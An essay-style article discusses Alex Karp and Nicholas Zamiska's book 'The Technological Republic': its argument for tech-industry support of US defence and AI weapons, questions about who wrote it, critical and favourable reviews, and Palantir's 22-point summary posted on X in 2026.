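Karp and Zamiska initialled the book's preface in November 2024. Just before publication, they adapted part of the book into an essay for *The Atlantic*, and Ma (2025) reported on the essay for *Fortune*. Crown Currency, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published the book in the United States on 18 February 2025, and the Bodley Head published it in Britain. It debuted at number one on the *New York Times* bestseller list, and the American broadcaster NPR chose it as one of its books of the year, according to Penguin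 Random House (2025). It was also a *Sunday Times* bestseller in Britain, where Vintage published the paperback in 2026.

### The argument and its place for AI

Karp and Zamiska begin with Silicon Valley's history of military work. For a time after the Second World War, factories in Santa Clara County, California, made all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. Fairchild, whose semiconductor division started there, built equipment for the CIA's spy satellites. Lockheed, Westinghouse and other companies employed thousands of people on weapons work in Silicon Valley into the 1990s. Karp and Zamiska trace the habit of mixing science with politics to the country's founders. James Madison, for example, took nearly forty measurements of a dead weasel to test a French theory that American animals were degenerate versions of European ones.

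In their account, both sides then abandoned the partnership. The government gave up the kind of large-scale research that had produced the atomic bomb and the internet, and left the next breakthroughs to the market. The market rewarded online advertising, shopping and video sharing, so engineers built those. Review of Democracy's *America's Discontent with Democracy* (2025) describes the resulting problem: the engineers best able to build software for modern war are also the most reluctant to work with the military.

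Karp and Zamiska then make the moral argument that because technology companies grew rich thanks to American education, law and capital markets, their engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to help defend the nation and work out what it stands for. They want engineers to protect the advantage that the United States and its allies hold over their adversaries. In an extract for the news site Semafor, Karp and Zamiska (2025) say this will take closer collaboration between the state and the technology industry, because lasting peace often depends on a credible threat of war. They think AI will replace nuclear weapons as the basis of this deterrence.

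The history supports a broader conclusion than the one Karp and Zamiska stress. In November 1944, President Roosevelt wrote to his chief science administrator, Vannevar Bush, about using the lessons of wartime research in peacetime, for public health among other things. A software company could meet its obligation to the country by improving hospitals or tax collection. The preface refers to "the most pressing challenges" in general, but most of the attention goes to defence, which is also a large part of Palantir's business.

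The case for AI weapons also depends on the assumption that America's rivals will build them whatever Americans do. That may well be true, but building them isn't necessarily the only sensible response. The United States and the Soviet Union assumed much the same about each other and still negotiated limits on nuclear arms.

In the preface, Karp and Zamiska write that AI presents, for the first time in history, "a plausible challenge to our species for creative supremacy". They also expect advanced AI, from language models to swarms of autonomous robots, to upend the global order. They think that without AI, the West might have avoided questions of national identity and purpose for years or even decades. They seem to reason that a society about to acquire such powerful tools needs to know soon what it wants them for.

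That is a good reason to have the discussion now, but it gives little guidance on what to conclude. Someone who accepted both claims could just as easily call for strict regulation or an international treaty as for an alliance between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley.

### Two executives and a political theory

At the end of the preface, Karp and Zamiska describe Palantir as an attempt to combine theory and action. The company's software and work in the world are the action, and the book offers "the beginnings of an articulation of the theory".

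If Palantir's work is the book's theory put into practice, readers can fairly judge the theory by Palantir's contracts, including those with immigration enforcement. The book is also hard to treat as private opinion, so Karp and Zamiska cannot easily disown an awkward passage as unrelated to the company.

Karp and Zamiska foresaw some unease about executives writing a political treatise. They concede that others might prefer a cleaner division between business and the state, but say that "purity comes at a cost". In their view, people who build technology that affects nearly everyone have a responsibility to state and defend their beliefs, and should not leave the subject to academics. This is a good argument for openness, since the public is better off knowing what a military contractor's leaders think, but it doesn't address the worry that those leaders might hold their views because they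 profit from them.

### Who wrote what

Karp and Zamiska both hold the copyright, and the literary agent Sloan Harris represented them both, according to Penguin Random House's announcement of the book. The jacket, however, calls Karp "one of tech's boldest thinkers" and Zamiska his deputy.

The endorsements in the British hardback focus even more on Karp. The columnist David Ignatius begins with "Alex Karp's book" and names Zamiska two sentences later. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, mentions only Karp. The retired general James Mattis names both men but ends by calling Karp a patriot. Stanford Law School, which has reason to promote Karp as a graduate, introduces the argument as his and then adds that he wrote the book with Zamiska. But this wording is poor evidence of who did the writing, because a well-known chief executive sells more copies than his deputy and most endorsers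 probably know Karp better.

In the acknowledgments, Karp and Zamiska say they hope to occupy a "rich space" between political, business and academic treatises. The essayist Tanner Greer quotes the passage in The Scholar's Stage's *Book Notes*. It does not show how the two divided the work, since they write as "we", as almost any co-authors would.

Another approach is to compare the book with each man's earlier views. This is possible for Karp, whose biographer, Michael Steinberger, had extraordinary access to him. Axios' *How Palantir's Alex Karp went full MAGA* (2025) describes Steinberger's *The Philosopher in the Valley* as a chronicle of how a self-described leftist came to help power President Trump's agenda. Zamiska has no biographer, and his known newspaper stories are news reports that reveal little about his politics. The 2023 essay makes Karp the likelier source of the argument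 about AI weapons, but even that is uncertain because Zamiska works on other texts that Karp signs alone.

The TIME essay may show traces of both men. It quotes Goethe, which suits Karp, who earned his doctorate in Frankfurt. It also praises at length Kingman Brewster, the head of Yale, who said in 1970 that he doubted black revolutionaries could get a fair trial anywhere in the United States and who kept his job when the vice president called for his resignation. Zamiska, unlike Karp, has two degrees from Yale. These are only hints, since many people quote Goethe and Karp may admire Brewster too.

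Zamiska alone narrates the audiobook of *The Technological Republic*. This is also only weak evidence that he did more than edit the text.

Zamiska probably did much of the drafting. Karp had a large company to run, and the two already had a routine for writing together. If Zamiska is the former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, he had also written for a living. The ideas are harder to attribute, because after so many years of conversation even they may not remember who first thought of what.

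### How reviewers received it

The publisher's quotations from reviews are an unreliable guide to how the book was received. The front cover of the British paperback quotes one word from the *Financial Times*, "Fascinating", but the fuller quotation inside reads "fascinating, if at times disturbing".

In a warm review in Quillette (2025), Brian Stewart found the book's case for a renewed commitment to the nation compelling. He placed the book in a line of criticism that began with Peter Thiel, Palantir's co-founder, who had accused Google and similar companies of a parochialism that weakened America against its rivals. In *The Technological Republic (Review)*, Robbins, a scholar of nineteenth-century American literature, also agreed with most of the book's conclusions but had reservations about its method. She noted that the chapters are short and that Karp and Zamiska often mention a historical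 figure without taking the time to make their point.

Greer's review is far more hostile, and it is damaging because he shares Karp and Zamiska's goal of an American elite of engineers and industrialists who feel bound to their country. He believes the United States had one between about 1870 and 1930. That elite had a political coalition behind it, an economic base that gave its members common interests, and its own schools and customs. Greer complains that Karp and Zamiska never ask whether today's engineers have any of these or how they could get them.

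Greer also accuses Karp and Zamiska of refusing to take a stand on anything that matters. They call for a return to national values without naming those values. He applies one of their own sentences to the book, concluding that it "says nothing wrong and nothing much at all".

Greer overstates this. Palantir's later summary of the book includes definite positions on contentious subjects such as conscription and German and Japanese rearmament. He is more convincing about national purpose. Karp and Zamiska ask in the preface what the country is and what it stands for, and they hope that the book "prompts a discussion". That would be a reasonable aim for most first books, but their main complaint about other leaders is that those leaders won't commit themselves.

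Noel Castree, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, liked the book's diagnosis better than its remedy. In a review republished by his university, he welcomed the call for moral leadership but doubted that technology executives would serve the public interest voluntarily. He expected that to require regulation, which Karp and Zamiska neglect. They do not appear to have answered either reviewer directly, and Zamiska's reply at Yale to the question about regulation doesn't answer Castree's objection.

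Castree also pointed out that a book alone will not change an industry. The economists and politicians who made free-market ideas dominant spent some fifty years building a network of think tanks, academics and business leaders. Palantir's foundation, with its journal and conferences, looks like a small start on a similar network.

The defence analyst William Hartung rejected the book's purpose. In *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren't Just Greedy*, Hartung (2025) was happy for Americans to unite around a common goal, as long as it wasn't a supposedly more efficient way to build "killing machines". His disagreement is deeper than Greer's or Castree's, because a better plan for carrying out the book's programme would make him more opposed to it.

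### Twenty-two points on X

On Saturday 18 April 2026, Palantir published a 22-point post on X titled "The Technological Republic, in brief". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'* that it had 32 million views. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so this figure overstates how many people read all 22 points, but the post must have reached many more people than the book.

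According to the summary, Silicon Valley owes America a "moral debt" and should help fight violent crime as well as foreign enemies. The summary also states that the United States should consider ending its all-volunteer military so that everyone shares the risk of war, and that public servants should earn competitive pay. It describes the disarmament of Germany after 1945 as having gone too far and Japan's pacifism as no longer serving its purpose. It calls for American companies to build AI weapons because the country's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates". The point that drew the most scrutiny was that some cultures have proved "middling, and worse, regressive and harmful".

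Much of this sounds harsher as a list than it would in a book, where each claim has pages of history around it. But Palantir chose the format, and a company that works for immigration enforcement could have expected the line about cultures to cause trouble.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman attacked the post in *The Tech Oligarch's Republic*, published in Forever Wars. He saw it as a programme that would enrich Palantir while presenting the spending as a moral duty. Arms makers have always done that, but he thought AI added a new danger: the government could come to depend on the companies that supply the models and on those, like Palantir, that connect the models to its data. He cited a February 2026 clash between the Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic as an early result.

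Ackerman also argued that the phrase "Silicon Valley" obscures a labour dispute. In his view, Google's chief executive had no objection to military AI, but engineers resisted it, and Palantir's post was an attempt to shame them.

Ackerman is largely right about the engineers, since Karp and Zamiska had singled out Google's employees in TIME two years earlier. But he admits that he had not read far into the book, and this weakens his charge that the post is ahistorical for ignoring Silicon Valley's military origins, which are the subject of the book's first chapter. He also writes that the post erased any difference between Karp's views and Palantir's, though the preface had already erased most of it in 2024.

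*Palantir's Manifesto Is a Return to American Tradition*, published in The American Mind, a magazine of the conservative Claremont Institute, defends the post. According to the article, the older arms companies are so closely tied to the government that they don't need to state their beliefs, while Palantir is still small beside them and has to argue for its place. Private companies with royal charters founded the colonies of Virginia and Massachusetts Bay, and private industry armed the country in both world wars. The article compares AI to gunpowder, which a country had to master whether or not it liked the consequences, and argues that it is better for democracies to have such weapons, under oversight, than to let their adversaries set the terms.

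Like Ackerman, the magazine treats the post as partly a bid for business, but the two disagree about whether the public should mind. The gunpowder comparison is a good reason for the United States to acquire military AI, but it has no bearing on how much power the suppliers should have. The article also says that, without clear guidance from the state, companies like Palantir must define their own role and terms of participation. Its colonial precedent suggests the opposite, because the Crown chartered the companies and kept the right to regulate them.
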